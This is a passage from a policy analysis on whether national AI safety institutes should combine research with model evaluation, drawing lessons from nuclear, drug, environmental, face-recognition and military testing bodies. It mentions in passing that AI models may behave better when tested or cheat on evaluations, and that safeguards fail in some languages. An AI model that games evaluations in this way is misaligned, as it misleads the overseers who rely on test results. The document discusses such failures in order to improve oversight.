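Canada has divided the work between the government and a research charity from the beginning. The industry ministry leads the institute, and the National Research Council, a government research agency, carries out projects that the government chooses. The charity, CIFAR, runs a separate grant programme (Brooks, 2024, *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute*). According to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, the grants support research led by the investigators, while the government's projects include joint tests with other countries and advice for developers and the public.

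Canada's grant programme is worth $27 million. Its co-directors planned to start with current and emerging risks rather than the possibility that a superhuman AI could threaten humanity's survival, according to *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* (Lowey, 2025). *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) reports that the programme awarded $2.4 million in 2025.

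This arrangement lets scientists stay at their universities, and the ministry doesn't have to compete with AI companies for full-time staff. It also makes it harder for a minister to stop research they dislike than if the ministry did the work itself. But researchers who choose their own questions may not answer the ones that testers have. Canada's government-directed projects can address some of those questions, but only if the officials who choose the projects know enough to see which ones are being missed.

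Canada has also begun to pay for research on an agenda that Britain set. In February 2026 CIFAR committed $1 million to AISI's Alignment Project, and four Canadian research teams joined it. Each team will receive up to $165,000 a year (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). This was a cheap way for Canada to enter a field that its programme hadn't initially emphasised. Because AISI's staff decided which alignment problems mattered, they have also influenced what some Canadian scientists work on.

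Singapore and South Korea put their institutes inside research organisations. In May 2024 Singapore renamed an existing centre at Nanyang Technological University as its AI safety institute, with funding of about S$10 million a year, according to Wikipedia's *Artificial intelligence safety institute*. South Korea placed its institute under the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state laboratory. Testers in both countries share an employer with researchers, although this doesn't guarantee that they work together.

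The Korean and Japanese institutes held their first joint technical workshop on 8 and 9 October 2026, attended by 30 researchers, engineers and others. Akinai (春夏冬, 2026), in *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合*, reports that the Koreans presented their work on policy, model evaluation and multimodal red-teaming (attacking models that handle images or sound as well as text). An institute can learn a method this way without inventing it, if it sends people who can follow the details.

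### A regulator and a group of agencies

Unlike most institutes, the EU's AI Office needs research to enforce a law. The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and the Office has to judge whether they have done enough. It may miss a danger if it demands too little testing, but developers will waste money on uninformative tests if it demands too much.

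In February 2026, staff from the Office and the Commission's Joint Research Centre published a paper in *Science* on how evaluations can provide meaningful information about risks without imposing an excessive burden (European Commission, *New paper in Science*, 2026). If a regulator left this research to developers, it would let them help decide how much work the law requires of them. The Office also runs its own tests, rather than relying only on companies' reports.

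France built its institute, INESIA, out of four existing bodies: the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, a government team called PEReN that gives regulators technical help, and the national measurement laboratory, LNE. The government inaugurated it on 31 January 2025. LNE (2025) said it had specialised in measuring AI for more than 15 years and had carried out over 1,500 evaluations of robots and of systems that process language and images.

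Few new institutes could match LNE's 15 years of measuring AI. But that work began long before today's chatbots, so many of the evaluations must have been of much simpler systems. LNE's staff know how to design a careful measurement, but they still have to learn how a frontier model can cheat on one. France can call on Inria's researchers and ANSSI's security specialists for help. Japan's experience suggests that a government shouldn't count on such partners working as a single team, because J-AISI also linked strong organisations and struggled to coordinate them.

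### What the international network does

On 21 November 2024 the members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco, six months after agreeing in Seoul to cooperate. Its *Mission Statement* (2024) described the members as technical organisations that would help governments and society understand the risks of advanced AI and "suggest solutions". Research on making models safer was therefore within the network's original purpose.

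In December 2025 the members met in San Diego, made Britain the network's coordinator and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They had refocused on the science behind evaluation, as AISI explained in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. India, which isn't a member, hosted their next meeting during its AI summit in February 2026. In the paper they released then, they agreed that evaluators should have a clear purpose for each test.

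The network published its first full guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026. It is for outside evaluators and covers how to choose a test, get a model to perform at its best, keep records and fix common faults. It also explains how to compare results when institutes use different amounts of computing power or different scoring rules. The guidance adds to earlier advice from NIST, so smaller members don't have to write their own from scratch.

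Three members published papers around the same time, which AISI summarised in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026):

- Singapore's institute discussed how to test a complete AI system, such as a company's customer service agent, rather than only the model inside it.
- Canada's argued that evaluators should publish as much as possible about their aims and methods, but withhold sensitive test data and details of successful attacks.
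- France's advised evaluators with little time or money to decide first which results would change somebody's decision, then run light tests and go deeper only if those find something.

This guidance doesn't make a model safer by itself. The network concentrates on measurement, and it seems to have settled on work that all ten governments can support, including an American administration that avoids the word "safety". Members that want to pool money for alignment research do it elsewhere, as Canada and Australia do by supporting the Alignment Project. Countries have therefore already partly separated research from evaluation, and none has had to give up either.

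### Testing the same models together

The network had run three joint testing exercises by July 2025. Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second, in February 2025, which tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, reports that every member except the United States took part. Australia drew on researchers from Data61, part of its national science agency.

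The models' safeguards held up better in some languages than in others, and AI graders weren't equally reliable in all of them. This matters to a country that borrows tests, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in another language, and a grader that works well in English may not detect that the safeguard failed.

J-AISI could help lead this exercise even though, by its own government's account, it wasn't able to evaluate models by itself. It had access to people who could write and judge prompts in Japanese, which the other institutes needed. Small institutes can contribute a good deal this way. Evaluators in London are unlikely to know whether a model's answer in Swahili or Malay would seem harmful to a native speaker.

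The third joint testing exercise covered AI agents, including how well they can hack. Its main purpose was to work out how to test agents consistently, rather than to rank the models. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the hacking tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

Joint tests can reveal faults that a single institute would miss. Suppose two teams give the same agent the same 50 tasks and get success rates of 20% and 40%. The difference is unlikely to be luck, so at least one setting probably matters more than the teams thought. They can change the settings one at a time until they find it, but both teams need people who understand the test well enough to investigate. A team that only ran the software and reported a score could help show that there was a problem but couldn't identify the cause.

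### Can countries specialise?

Most countries could not build a full copy of AISI. Singapore's institute gets S$10 million a year, less than a tenth of AISI's budget, and even in Japan, one of the world's largest economies, the institute had only about 30 staff in March 2026. If every small country tried to do everything AISI does, each would do most of it badly, and they would all compete for the same few specialists.

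IFP's budget for the US center gives a rough idea of what countries could save by sharing the development of tests. IFP allowed $24.6 million a year for developing tests and standards and $13.7 million for monitoring the field and running tests. If all ten members of the network spent both amounts, the total would be $383 million a year. If only two members paid for development and all ten paid for monitoring and running tests, the total would be about $186 million, and the network would still have two independent sets of tests to compare.

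The real saving would differ, because American salaries are high and some members would never pay for such a large programme. But the calculation suggests that countries can save a lot by sharing methods while each keeps the ability to run tests. AISI already helps with this through Inspect, which other institutes use.

Countries have specialised somewhat, without a plan to do so. Singapore has led work on testing in many languages, and Canada pays university researchers. J-AISI works a good deal on standards. Its staff help run the Japanese side of the main international committee on AI, which has been working on a framework for checking whether AI systems meet standards.

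The usual objection to giving up research is that a country will then depend on foreign methods. This dependence may not matter much for widely shared risks, since a good test of whether a model can break into a Windows network should work as well in Canberra as in London. It matters more for risks that foreign researchers have little reason to study, such as a model that gives dangerous medical advice in one country's language, or an AI system that runs that country's power grid.

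Borrowing tests is also hardest for the most dangerous subjects. The Canadian paper recommends withholding test data on hacking and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Close allies might still share such tests privately. Other countries would have to build their own or trust somebody else's conclusions.

Specialising in pre-release testing is riskier still. If the other members had relied on Britain to test new models, they would all have lost their tester in September 2026, when Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 from organisations outside the United States, as Kelly reported. J-AISI could not have taken over the testing. It signed a cooperation agreement with Anthropic in October 2025, but the main terms Japan's Cabinet Office listed were sharing information, developing tools and exchanging views, not early access to models.

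Relying on the United States instead would also have had problems, because in June the White House had told the US center to stop publishing its assessments. American officials could still have shared results privately, but their allies would have had no right to them.

A country that specialised in research would be less exposed to such decisions, but it would still need someone to tell its ministers about new models. It is therefore safer for small countries to leave most research to others than to leave all testing to them. Even a team of 10 or 20 people could run borrowed tests on released models, check them in the local language, and ask informed questions about results from abroad. Some of its members would need research experience, as Japan has found, but the team wouldn't need a research programme as broad as Britain's.

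## What do older safety regulators show?

AI safety institutes are only about three years old, so nobody knows how one would fare over decades with or without its own researchers. The six older safety bodies below have much longer records. Four do both research and regulation, and two mainly test what others have made. Stein and colleagues compared auditing systems at a single point in time, but governments have reorganized five of these six bodies, so their histories also give some idea of what happens after such changes.

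| Body | Who did the research | Who judged the product | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear regulators | A division that developed reactors, then the regulator's own office | Licensing staff | Congress split the agency in 1974 |
| US biologics center | Scientists who also review products | Largely the same scientists | Most of one office moved to the drug center in 2003 |
| US Environmental Protection Agency | A central research office | Offices for air, water and chemicals | The agency closed the research office in 2025 |
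| French nuclear regulators | A separate institute | The regulator | The two merged in 2025 |
| NIST face recognition tests | Vendors, with NIST studying how to measure | NIST measures and buyers decide | Little |
| Pentagon test office | Weapons developers | The office, which reports to the defence secretary and Congress | The defence secretary cut it in 2025 |

### Nuclear regulators without a research budget

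Until the mid-1970s, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States. Its reactor development division, run by the engineer Milton Shaw, controlled the safety research. The licensing staff had to decide whether a plant was safe, but they could only ask for experiments. Idaho National Laboratory's *The Shaw Effect* (2024), a chapter on the site where the AEC did much of this research, concludes that the licensing staff's research needs went unmet because they had no budget of their own.

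Those needs were growing quickly. In 1963 a New Jersey utility announced a 515-megawatt plant, and within two years manufacturers were designing reactors about twice as large. If a pipe broke and the cooling water escaped, the fuel in such a reactor would stay hot enough to melt. Preventing a meltdown depended on a backup system that pumped in more water, and nobody had tested one in a large reactor.

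The AEC planned to study the problem by cutting off the cooling water in a 50-megawatt reactor called LOFT. Construction began in October 1964, and the AEC expected to run the test in the winter of 1968. By early 1970, it did not expect the main experiments to begin until late 1974. *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992), a history sponsored by the AEC's successor, attributes the delay to a badly managed contractor, a redesign, strict new quality standards and tight budgets. Shaw also gave priority to the breeder reactor, a future design that would produce more fuel than it used. Spending on safety research for the kind of reactor that utilities were buying fell from more than $30 million a year in the mid-1960s to about $23 million between 1968 and 1971.

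In late 1970, researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a model reactor with a nine-inch core. They let the reactor's water out through a break and then turned on the emergency cooling. About 90% of the emergency water flowed out through the break without reaching the core. Real systems might have worked better, because commercial plants had two to four cooling loops and the model had only one. But the licensing staff were unprepared for the result, and they had more than 50 plant applications under review.

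In June 1971 the AEC issued interim rules before its own task force had finished studying the problem. The rules would have forced some plants to cut power by an estimated 2% to 8%. Critics attacked the rules as too weak, and the AEC lost public trust, partly because it had tried to keep the test results quiet. Walker thinks the technical problems were solvable, and engineers eventually solved them.

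A separate research budget might not have prevented all this. The contractor would still have been badly managed, and Walker found it unclear how strongly the licensing staff had objected to Shaw's choices. But with their own budget, the staff could at least have paid for the experiments they needed most, which were on how an accident would unfold if the engineering failed. Shaw thought such experiments wasteful because good engineering could prevent an accident.

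An AI institute that relies on developers' safety research could have the same problem, with less time and authority than the AEC had. Reactors took years to build, so the AEC could permit construction and settle some questions later, before the plant opened. An AI institute may have only weeks before a release, and most have no authority to make a developer restrict its model.

### Checking a claim and developing a product

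The U.S. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in the *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974*. It moved licensing to a new agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and reactor development to another, which the Energy Department absorbed three years later. Congress also gave the NRC its own research office, so the regulator could still do research after it was separated from the promotion of nuclear power.

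This arrangement depends on distinguishing confirmatory research, which checks a claim about a product, from developmental research, which tries to create or improve one. Testing whether emergency water reaches the core is confirmatory, and designing a better pump is developmental. Both may need the same engineers and laboratory. But showing that the pump fails counts as success only for the people checking it.

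West, Thomas and Iyengar, who worked in the NRC's research office, describe how it divides its projects in *A Strong and Viable Technical Service Organization*. Companies are responsible for the safety of their plants and have to supply the data to demonstrate it. When that data leaves doubts, the licensing offices ask for confirmatory research, usually a short project with a fixed schedule. Because companies don't always look far enough ahead, the research office also does "forward looking" work on problems it expects within a few years and long-term work on problems about five or more years away.

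One example concerns the sumps that collect water in a reactor building after an accident so that pumps can reuse it. The NRC's research office first ran small studies to see whether chemical reactions could help clog the sumps. When these suggested a problem, the NRC and the industry ran joint experiments to define it. The NRC then used a larger study of its own to identify what companies still had to investigate. The NRC can share the cost of an experiment with a company, but it interprets the data and makes the regulatory decision itself. An AI institute that does joint research with developers could adopt the same rule.

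The distinction divides AI mitigation research in two. AISI's study of whether removing dangerous training data makes protein models safer was mostly confirmatory, because it tested whether a proposed safeguard works. Its research on debate is developmental, because it is meant to produce a method developers could use. Building tests, studying how models cheat and finding new ways to attack safeguards are also confirmatory. An institute could therefore learn a lot about safeguards without designing any, which would avoid much of the self-review problem.

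The line isn't always clear, even for reactors. A 1977 amendment, recorded in the U.S. Code (2016), required the NRC to plan projects to develop "new or improved safety systems", which sounds developmental.

A more serious difficulty for AI is that nobody has yet shown that an alignment method will work on models much more capable than today's. Reactor regulators in the 1960s had something to check because companies applying to build reactors proposed emergency cooling systems. If AI developers don't produce good candidate methods, an institute that does only confirmatory research can only report that they are missing, and somebody else has to develop them.

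### Did the research help the regulator?

Having a research office didn't guarantee that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) got useful research. In 1983 the GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the NRC had not documented how its safety research met its regulatory needs. The auditors wanted it to plan projects around specific regulatory questions, track their progress, tell potential users about the results and record whether anybody used them. An AI safety institute could easily record whether anyone used its research, and that record would be better evidence of the research's value than a list of publications.

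GAO's *Nuclear Safety Research Responsiveness to Regulatory Needs and Coordination* (1983) also looked at overlap between the NRC's research and that of the Energy Department, which was studying the same technologies for different purposes. It accepted that the NRC had to duplicate some of this research to protect its independence.

The National Academies' 1986 report *Eliminating Barriers to an Effective Program of Nuclear Safety Research* described further obstacles, some inside the NRC and others in its dealings with Congress and the White House budget office.

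By the time West and colleagues wrote their paper, the office started research only when the commissioners or the regulatory offices needed it and agreed to it. This probably makes the research more useful to them. It also makes the office a poor model for an institute whose scientists set their own agenda, because a researcher who suspects a new danger has to persuade someone else that it is worth studying. The long-term projects give researchers some room to pursue their own questions.

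The NRC reorganised again in 2026 to speed up licensing. According to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Reorganization Aligns Staff to Changes in Commission's Strategic Direction* (2026), only a new law could abolish the research office, but the NRC intends to make its research programme the "right" size and use research by others, including the Energy Department. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC reviews first 100 days after reorganization* reports that the agency as a whole lost about 500 employees, net of hiring, between July 2024 and June 2026.

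The Energy Department also promotes nuclear power, so the plan could partly restore the arrangement that Congress ended in 1974. The NRC would still be better placed than the AEC's licensing staff, because it can commission its own studies. Its researchers also maintain computer models for independent analyses of new reactor designs, according to the NRC's *Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research*. Engineers have refined such models against experiments for decades. AI institutes have no comparable way to calculate how an AI model will behave before testing it.

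### Scientists who also review products

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) combines research and review more closely than the NRC does. Its Center for Biologics Evaluation and Research (CBER) handles products such as vaccines, blood and gene therapies. The center has about 450 research scientists, according to the FDA's *CBER's Research Scientists*, and most of them also review companies' products.

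According to FDA slides, these researcher-reviewers examine the scientific reasoning behind a company's product, early evidence that it works, the production method and the quality tests. The FDA reasons that scientists with active laboratories understand the newest techniques and can therefore judge the data that companies produce with them. Cohen and Levinthal similarly argued that companies that do their own research are better able to use outside knowledge.

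Researcher-reviewers can propose their own projects, and some are partly developmental, but many of the projects produce data and tools for a whole class of products. A better way to measure the strength of vaccines helps every vaccine maker, so the scientist who invented it has little stake in any one company's application. An AI institute could likewise publish methods that any developer can use, though its staff might still be too fond of a method they invented.

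Outside scientists also review the laboratories. The FDA says their reports go to an advisory committee for approval, and that managers consider them when allocating money. Few AI institutes have reviews this regular.

Finding time for both jobs seems harder. In a review, the FDA's Science Board, a panel of advisers, suggested setting aside "protected time" for research and sending scientists on sabbaticals to university laboratories. It hoped these measures would support the combined role and help the center recruit and keep good people. An earlier panel, set up in 1996, had looked back over four decades and warned the FDA that many similar reforms had failed for lack of resources. AI institutes can expect the same pressure, because model launches have deadlines that research projects often lack.

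The FDA partly dismantled the arrangement in 2002 and 2003, when it moved the review of many therapeutic biological products to its drug center. Of the 213 full-time posts in the office concerned, 150 went to the drug center and 63 stayed in the biologics center. Kathryn Zoon, who ran the biologics center, warned in October 2002 that the change made it significantly harder to keep staff, according to The Gray Sheet's *CBER Reorganization Poses "Significant" Staff Retention Issues* (2002).

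Her warning is some evidence that scientists value the combined job, though people often dislike being reorganised for any reason. It doesn't show whether the quality of product reviews rose or fell after the move. A fair test would compare the decisions of researcher-reviewers with those of full-time reviewers on similar products.

The biologics center also has advantages that most AI institutes lack. Companies need its approval to sell their products, so they have to hand over detailed manufacturing data. A company also can't easily change how it makes a vaccine between the review and the sale, whereas an AI developer can adjust a model in an afternoon. But reviewers of a new gene therapy, like evaluators of a new model, often lack an established test for the risks that worry them. When they do, a reviewer with research experience is probably worth the extra cost.

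### Moving researchers closer to the people who decide

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) kept its researchers apart from the officials who write rules. Its Office of Research and Development had 1,540 positions at ten sites, and the agency designed it to be insulated from politics, according to Fox LA's *EPA's research and development office eliminated; thousands laid off* (2025). Offices responsible for subjects such as air and water used its findings.

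The research office also ran the Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS), which estimated how harmful individual chemicals are. EPA scientists reviewed the research, outside experts checked their work, and the public could comment before the EPA published an estimate. Other health agencies used the estimates too, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker*. This was confirmatory research on products that companies were already making and selling. Inside Climate News' *Dismantling of EPA's Scientific Research Arm Fulfills Key Chemical Industry Goal* reports that more than 80 industry groups asked the EPA in January 2025 to stop relying on the office's assessments.

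In July 2025 the EPA announced that it would close its research office. That October it launched a smaller science office, which it says has about 500 staff. The EPA moved other scientists into the offices that deal with air, water and similar subjects. Chemical Processing's *What Does a Much Smaller Office of Research and Development Mean?* lists the EPA's stated goals as saving money, improving the science and making research more useful to those offices. The last goal is reasonable and resembles what the GAO asked of the NRC in 1983. Maureen Gwinn told the House science committee that these offices now had more scientists than before and were responsible for defining their own research.

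The agency also lost many researchers. According to E&E News' *Where the 'Fork' took a bite out of EPA*, 456 people in the research office accepted the government's offer to resign, about 30% of its 1,540 positions. The EPA says it laid off nobody from the office as part of the reorganisation, which is consistent with that figure because it counts resignations. Eos' *Number of Scientific Publications from EPA Authors Has Dropped During Trump Administration* (2026) reports that EPA scientists had published 61 peer-reviewed papers by 5 May 2026. At that rate, they would publish just over half as many in 2026 as in 2024. Papers can take years to appear, so it is too early to attribute much of the fall to the new structure.

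IRIS left the EPA's research office in February 2026, and by June the agency was moving towards separate toxicity values for each of its programmes, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The memorandum the firm analysed didn't provide a new method or replacement values. Two offices could now set different values for the same chemical, and a company would naturally prefer the more lenient one.

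The Union of Concerned Scientists' *EPA Leadership Strip the Agency of Its Ability to Protect Us* reports that political appointees must approve new projects in the EPA's science office. The group opposes the agency's reorganisation, but it cites a memo to staff. If its account is right, this approval requirement threatens independent research more than moving scientists between offices does. AI institutes close to a head of government face a similar risk.

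France also brought researchers and regulators together in 2025, when it merged its nuclear research institute, IRSN, with its nuclear regulator, ASN. IRSN had studied nuclear risks and given expert advice, while ASN made the decisions. In 2024 IRSN gave ASN 179 expert opinions, according to a presentation by their successor, ASNR (2025). The merger was to combine 1,600 people from IRSN with 500 from ASN, according to a hearing at the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament. Other IRSN work went to the French atomic energy commission and the armed forces ministry. ASNR had a budget of €380 million for 2025.

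The government expected the merger of ASN and IRSN to improve cooperation in research and preserve the quality of the technical teams, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The trade union CGT argued in its *Annexe sur le projet de fusion ASN avec l'IRSN* that the person who takes a decision shouldn't control the risk assessment behind it. A regulator under pressure to keep a plant open could pressure its own experts more easily than another organisation's. But experts inside the regulator may find it easier to get data and to correct colleagues who misread a report.

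It is too early to know which effect is larger. The old regulator, ASN, reported that a survey had found no particular harm to staff despite their worries about the reform. It also expected to spend the beginning of 2025 resolving differences in how the two organisations worked. That would be a drawback for an AI institute, which could miss several model releases while its managers reconciled their procedures.

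Most AI institutes still resemble the old French arrangement, because they advise a separate body that makes the decisions. A government that turned its institute into a regulator would face the same objection the French union raised. France and the EPA also regulate things that change slowly. An expert opinion about a reactor can remain useful for years, and a chemical's formula doesn't change, but a report on an AI model may describe one that its developer has already replaced.

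### Testing without developing

NIST, the agency that houses the US center, has tested face recognition software since 2000. Machine Design's *Facial recognition software improves* explains that developers submit their algorithms and NIST runs them on photographs the developers have no access to. For a 2018 report, NIST tested 127 algorithms from 39 developers, the bulk of the industry. The software failed to find the matching face in 0.2% of searches, compared with 4% in 2014.

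Biometric Update's *Facial recognition 20 times more accurate with advances in convolutional neural networks* reports that this improvement came from developers adopting deep neural networks, a technology NIST didn't design. An evaluator can therefore be useful for decades without doing developmental research. NIST's tests may also have encouraged developers to improve their software, although they had plenty of other reasons to want it to be accurate. In 2017 NIST also ran a contest with IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research funder, that gave cash prizes for the most accurate algorithms. Such contests are a cheap way for an evaluator to encourage development without taking part in it.

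NIST still needed to do evaluation science. A single accuracy score for facial recognition software would be misleading, because software that accepts matches too readily mistakes one person for another, while stricter software misses genuine matches. Patrick Grother, who runs the tests, explains in Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018) that evaluators therefore plot these two error rates against each other. In 2019 NIST measured how the performance of nearly 200 algorithms varied between demographic groups, according to its *Face Technology Evaluations*. A vendor with poor results for one group had little reason to publish them.

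AI institutes can copy the practice of keeping test data secret, as the US center already has with PortBench. They can also consult outsiders on their methods, as NIST did when it published a draft test plan for comment in April 2012. But face recognition is much easier to score, because two photographs either show the same person or don't, and the software doesn't behave better when it is being tested. NIST could also ask much the same question for years.

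The incentives differ too. Customers want accurate face recognition, so a vendor with a bad score will try to improve. But a safeguard that makes an AI model refuse more requests may drive customers away. Publishing scores might therefore improve AI safety less than it improved face recognition, unless buyers or governments act on them.

### The Pentagon's independent testers

Congress created the Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after soldiers' M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun called the Sergeant York failed tests. The Senate voted for it 91 to 5, according to the Office of Senator Warren (2026). The office oversees trials of weapons under realistic conditions but doesn't develop them, so it has no design of its own to defend. It reports to both the defence secretary and Congress.

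On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office. In his memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he blamed "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" for slowing the delivery of weapons. He expected the cuts to save $300 million a year. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*, former senior defence officials said the cuts could get weapons to troops faster but risked removing critical independent oversight.

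The order cut the office from 126 civilian posts, 20 of them vacant, to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The posts listed in a table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) total 89 before the cut, rather than 126, then 30 in June 2025 and 45 by January 2026. The table may omit some posts, but it shows a partial recovery that critics of the cuts tend not to mention.

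The office also oversaw fewer weapons programmes. Its list fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025, partly because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged some. By the lower staff count, the office had about three programmes per post before the cut and nearly six just after it. With 45 posts and the same 173 programmes, it would have had just under four per post.

Those averages don't show the loss of specialists. Staff told the GAO that they had taken on more programmes, work in fields they didn't know, or both. They thought weapons with undocumented faults were now more likely to reach troops. They had an interest in saying so, but some gaps were specific, such as a shortage of expertise in electronic warfare. An AI institute with one expert on biological weapons would have the same problem if that person left.

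The test office had also relied on a non-profit contractor, the Institute for Defense Analyses, to manage its test data. When work on the contract stopped, staff had trouble getting the data for about two months. An AI institute that outsources its tests should keep its own copy of the records.

Weapons programmes can sometimes avoid the testers. By February 2026 the testing office's list included only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track development route, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Staff feared that the armed forces would use such routes to avoid testing that the law requires. AI developers can avoid testing without a special route, because it is mostly voluntary for them.

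In a separate audit in December 2025, the GAO recommended involving testers earlier, when the Pentagon is still planning how to acquire a weapon. The Pentagon accepted seven of the 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. Early involvement lets engineers fix faults while changes are still easy to make, as when OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of its safeguards.

The Pentagon's testers also have some advantages over AI evaluators. A missile doesn't behave better because it is being tested, as an AI model might, and most weapons take years to develop, so testers have more time.

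The office's legal independence has done more to keep it open than to preserve its capacity. After the cuts, Congress required the defence secretary to request enough money for the office to do its duties. But by the end of July 2026 the Pentagon had removed the office's unclassified annual reports from its website, according to the Office of Senator Warren. The EPA closed its research office even though a 1981 law requires a separate research programme and Congress had cited that law again in its 2026 budget, according to Inside Climate News' *EPA Hits 40-Year Lows in Staffing*. Jay Obernolte's bill to write the US center into law might therefore keep the center open without ensuring that it has enough testers or can publish what they find.

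## How could the two roles be combined or separated?

A government can have both research and evaluation without giving both jobs to one institute. The table compares five ways of dividing the work. Institutes often mix these designs. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) employs its own researchers and pays outside ones.

| Design | Who sets the agenda | Who gets access to models | Where self-review could arise | What a budget cut does |
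|---|---|---|---|---|
| One institute with separate teams | Its director, within ministers' priorities | Testers, and researchers through joint projects | Testers judge safeguards their colleagues helped to improve | The director chooses which team shrinks |
| Two public bodies | The head of each body | The evaluator; the research body needs its own agreements | Only if the bodies share staff or projects | Ministers can close one and keep the other |
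| An evaluator with a few researchers and a grant fund | The evaluator picks questions and applicants propose the work | The evaluator; grant holders mostly use public models | The evaluator tests a safeguard it paid for | New grants stop first |
| A public body that licenses private evaluators | The public body sets standards and the evaluators choose methods | The private evaluators, by right if a law says so | Evaluators check repairs they recommended | Developers keep paying for tests, but supervision weakens |
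| Non-profit evaluators that also do research | Their leaders and donors | Whoever the developers invite | A non-profit tests a safeguard it helped develop | The effect depends on donors and customers, not ministers |

### One public body or two?

AISI is the closest example of a combined institute. When its agents attacked real targets in July 2026, it already employed people who could investigate why. Separate teams in such an institute limit how much staff review their own work, but the teams share a director, who may have to approve an embarrassing report on a developer's model a week after announcing a joint project with that developer.

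If research and evaluation were split between two public bodies, the research agency could work closely with developers while the evaluator stayed independent of them. The evaluator would still need some researchers. When the U.S. Congress separated nuclear licensing from reactor development in 1974, it gave the new regulator a research office. In AI, the evaluator would probably continue to work on evaluation science, including how to attack safeguards, and the research agency would work on alignment and design new safeguards.

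Small institutes could hardly afford to split into two bodies. By IFP's figures, the US center's $15 million pays for about 26 people. Two bodies of 13 would each need a director, lawyers and secure computers, and they would compete for the same recruits. Moving an expert between them in an emergency would also take longer than moving someone between teams in one institute.

Some American lawmakers are more interested in where in government the center belongs. It is part of the Commerce Department, whose main purpose, promoting economic growth, could conflict with the center's work on safety. Transformer reports that lawmakers have discussed moving the center to the Energy, State or War Department, and that the House science committee's bill calls for a study of whether the center should leave NIST. A move would change who oversees the center but would not separate its research from its testing.

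### Paying outsiders to do the research

An evaluator with a grant fund needs only enough researchers to choose good questions and judge the answers. Canada's arrangement is similar, except that a charity runs the grants. The conflict of interest is weaker than when an institute evaluates a safeguard its own staff designed, but officials who chose a project may still want it to seem worth the money. Grants are easy to cut because an institute can end a programme without dismissing anyone. Projects already under way may continue for a year or two, so the damage from a cut appears late.

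Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to rely less on early access to models, but they don't want it to become a research funder. One of their three proposals, from November 2026, is for AISI to support Britain's private assurance industry, the companies that test AI systems and check developers' claims about them. The government may want British firms to test AI in critical infrastructure such as power grids. AISI would help write the requirements for these firms, and the UK Accreditation Service would certify those that met them, which would help them win public and private contracts.

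Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that Britain's wider network of AI assurance organisations has created 12,500 jobs and adds more than £1 billion a year to the economy. The government thinks the industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030 with the right policies. That is so much more than £1 billion that it is safer to treat it as an ambition, though the two figures may not measure the same thing. Cavanaugh and Camilleri accept that AISI would need a wider mandate from ministers to take this on.

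Supporting the industry could also create a conflict of interest, because AISI would be helping companies whose tests it might later have to criticise. The Atomic Energy Commission was in a somewhat similar position, since it promoted the reactors it regulated. Leaving certification to another body reduces the problem, though AISI would still have helped write the requirements.

They also propose that AISI do deeper research with ARIA on one or more neglected subjects, and suggest tracing AI agents or verifying claims about AI systems. They think other countries might trust Britain to be an honest broker on such technical matters because AISI doesn't belong to either AI superpower.

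They oppose a funding role because it could overstretch AISI's technical staff. This is a fair concern, but the Alignment Project uses at most about 4% of those staff if advising its 60 projects takes the equivalent of three full-time researchers and reading the applications took one more. An ordinary funder also might not have attracted as much outside money as AISI did for the programme.

Handing the fund to ARIA would save AISI from reading applications, but AISI spends most of its time on the fund giving advice, which it would presumably want to continue. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also propose that AISI lend technical teams to ARIA, so their plan would take up AISI staff time too. AISI could perhaps choose the questions and advise the researchers while ARIA handled the applications and contracts. That would meet part of their objection without AISI giving up the grants.

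### When should a government do the testing itself?

Private testers would make a much bigger difference to an institute's workload than a change in who handles its grants. Stein and colleagues offer a three-step method for deciding when to use them:

1. Judge how critical the test is, from the risks, the cost of checking the developer's claims and the sensitivity of the information.
2. Ask who has the necessary staff, skills and access, or could build them most efficiently.
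3. Choose an auditor to match. Critical tests should go to a public body or to an auditor that a public body appoints, while private firms can do much of the rest.

To develop the method, they scored their nine auditing systems from 1 to 3 on up to seven factors. Some measures were crude, such as using salaries to represent how rare the auditors' skills were and the number of news search results to represent public concern. The average score was 2.66 for cybersecurity at nuclear plants and 2.43 for aviation, but only 1.43 for both company accounts and radio devices.

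Advanced AI scored between 1.7 and 2.86. The low end is close to the 1.5 for finance, where the public auditing staff is small, and the high end is above the score for nuclear cybersecurity. The method therefore can't settle how dangerous AI is. People who think the danger is small could apply the same three steps and leave nearly all the testing to private firms.

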